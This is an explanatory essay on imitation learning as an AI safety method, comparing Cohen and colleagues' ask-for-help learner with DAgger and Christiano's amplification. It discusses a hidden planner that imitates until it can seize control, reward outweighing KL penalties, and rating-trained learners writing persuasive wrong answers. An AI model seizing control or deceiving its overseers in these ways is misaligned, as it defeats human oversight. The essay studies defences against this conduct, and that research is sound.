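*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a blog post announcing the work, presents the result as a limit on what a hidden planner like Krueger's could achieve. Suppose one hypothesis is a planner that copies the expert until it sees an opportunity to seize control. When the opportunity comes, the true hypothesis assigns zero probability to seizing control, so the learner cannot do it.

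### Too many questions, and a missing truth

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. The learner considers 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, with $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. About three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly one recommendation in 25.

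The theoretical guarantees are far weaker. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$ in this example, so the limit on queries would allow the learner to query at every step. The theorem about bad events would give no useful bound unless $p$ were below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. Even with ten equally likely hypotheses, two actions and $\alpha=0.01$, $s$ is 504 million, and the true hypothesis might drop out with probability up to 10%.

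These numbers get worse for realistic experts. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, $s$ grows at least as fast as $w^{-4}$. If describing a person takes a program of 1,000 bits and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, $w$ is about $2^{-1000}$ and $s$ exceeds $10^{1200}$. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on $w$ is a weakness and don't know whether a better analysis could improve it. They suggest starting with a series of demonstrations. If each one rules out half the remaining hypotheses by weight, the true hypothesis doubles its share each time, so about 1,000 demonstrations would offset the low starting weight of a 1,000-bit description. The demonstrations would hardly help if each ruled out only a single minor hypothesis.

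The learner may also never stop asking. If it asks with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the sum of the cubes of these probabilities is finite, as the theorem requires. But it asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million, so somebody has to remain available to answer.

Realizability is a more basic problem. The proofs require the true model of the expert to be one of the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often infeasible because no computational model matches a real person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but leave that question for later work.

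The two-action tree shows what can go wrong. Suppose the learner's only hypotheses are that the expert always goes left and that the expert always goes right. The learner asks at the root, sees the expert go left, and permanently rules out the second hypothesis. It has found the better of its two policies and can't lock in the worse one. But if the robot then slips into the right half of the tree, where the expert would go right, the learner goes left without asking, because it asks only when its hypotheses disagree and it has only one left.

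### Asking first or correcting later

In DAgger, the expert can label a bad state only after the learner has reached it. On a cliff road, a learner that asks the expert first would drive over the edge on its own only if *every* hypothesis it took seriously gave that action some probability.

The expert also takes actions and sees their results, instead of labelling actions afterwards. But the expert has to be ready to take over at any moment for as long as the system runs. The stronger results also assume that the world and the expert respond the same way regardless of who chose the previous action. This assumption may fail if a client discovers that a program has been writing the emails, or if a person jerks the robot's arm when taking control.

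DAgger's theorems still apply when the policy class can't match the expert, though their bounds may then be weak. Unlike DAgger's, the guarantee for asking the expert before acting covers the first steps and needs no training runs, but it requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be true.

Practical methods combine features of both. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Cho (2017), whose learner follows DAgger but asks for help when its predicted error is above a threshold. Menda et al. (2019) hand control to the expert when several learners disagree enough. In Hoque et al. (2021), the learner keeps asking until its predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, so the expert answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often. In these experiments, asking for help limited losses while saving labels, but every experiment used an environment that restarts.

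### Which kind of safety the failures affect

| DAgger failure | Kind of safety it affects | Would asking first prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in on a worse policy | Competence | Yes, given a true hypothesis |
| Later policies get worse | Competence | Yes, given a true hypothesis |
| Rare disastrous mistakes | Competence | Yes, given a true hypothesis |
| The expert has skills the learner lacks | Competence | No |
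| The expert has hidden information | Competence | No |
| People give unreliable labels | Competence | Partly, because the expert acts in person |
| The expert is a faulty AI model | Both | No |

A learner that lacks a skill the expert has may see no reason to ask the expert for help, as at the fork before the narrow ledge. When the expert has information that the learner can't see, the learner stops asking once its hypotheses agree on how likely each expert action is, and from then on it guesses. The guarantee doesn't cover this second case, because it assumes the expert's choices depend only on the history that the learner also sees.

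Most of the failures involve no harmful aim, so they don't contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose claim is about extinction. That claim could be true even if a car learned to drive off a cliff. For the same reason, their argument doesn't support using imitation to control a car, or anything else that can do serious damage by mistake.

Copying another AI model is different from copying a human, because the expert may have harmful aims or a hidden flaw. Language models increasingly learn from other models, as in on-policy distillation, and the argument that no human has ever seized control does not directly apply in those cases. Krueger similarly argues that the imitated system needn't be a person, and that what matters is whether it plans over a long horizon.

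Several methods for fixing an incompetent learner also weaken imitation's protection against harmful aims. ADVISOR, A2D and RLIF use a reward, so the learner can pick up behaviour that the original expert would never show, which imitation was meant to prevent. AggreVaTe weakens the protection less because it scores each action as if the expert will finish the run, so an action gets no credit for a long plan that only the learner would carry out.

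A common compromise is to train on a reward and penalise the policy for diverging from an imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way. They show that the penalty is unreliable if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. Suppose a person would never take some harmful action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8, from the imitator at that decision. A large enough reward can outweigh this, although the divergence from the person's true behaviour would be infinite.

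*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends penalising departures from the cautious learner instead. It sums up this rule as "Don't do anything I might never do", whereas the usual penalty only rules out what the imitator *knows* the person would never do. The cautious learner may rule out too much. In an extreme case, it gives every outcome a probability of zero and leaves no policy to choose, so people may have to keep supervising the system.

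### Imitating more than one person

A faithful imitation of one person might work much faster than that person, but a commenter on Krueger's post doubts that it would be qualitatively more intelligent. Christiano's amplification proposal aims to go further. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of the current learner. A new learner learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, then replaces the copies, and the process repeats. Ideally, the final learner imitates a large organisation of people who each handle a small part of the problem. Since each part is something a person would do, the hope is that the whole remains as safe as imitation.

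The organisation grows quickly. If each person passes on five questions and there are six levels below the first, it contains 19,531 people. At ten minutes each, they would spend about 3,255 hours on one answer, which the learner has to match by itself. At some point it can't, so the gap in ability that Christiano illustrated with block stacking becomes normal.

Mistakes can also build up from round to round. Suppose the first learner answers 98% of questions correctly, and one wrong answer among the five makes the final answer wrong. The person with five copies is then right about 90% of the time. Even if each later learner imitates its expert perfectly, accuracy falls to 60% in the next round and 8% in the one after. The calculation is pessimistic, since a person may notice that an answer looks wrong, but it shows why the imitation has to be very good at every stage. The expert also keeps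 changing by design, but the results of Balakrishna and colleagues on changing experts depend on the labels stabilizing.

According to another commenter in the same discussion, the learner in Christiano's later version imitates only a small part of human behaviour, such as answering very simple questions, which it might learn exactly. The commenter adds that Krueger's problem returns at the higher levels, where a learner imitates the combined system. There, the overseer is meant to inspect the learner during training and steer it away from harmful behaviour. Asking when hypotheses disagree wouldn't solve this by itself, because a learner much smaller than the system it imitates is unlikely to have a true hypothesis about that system.

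Another version of amplification trains the learner on how highly the combined system rates its answers. The learner can then earn a good rating for an answer the system wouldn't have produced, just as a robot could earn one for stacking blocks slowly. But it may learn to write persuasive answers that are wrong, and it is no longer limited to what a person would do. Developers could use imitation for questions that they can break into pieces the learner can match, and ratings for the rest. Nobody yet knows how many important questions would need ratings.
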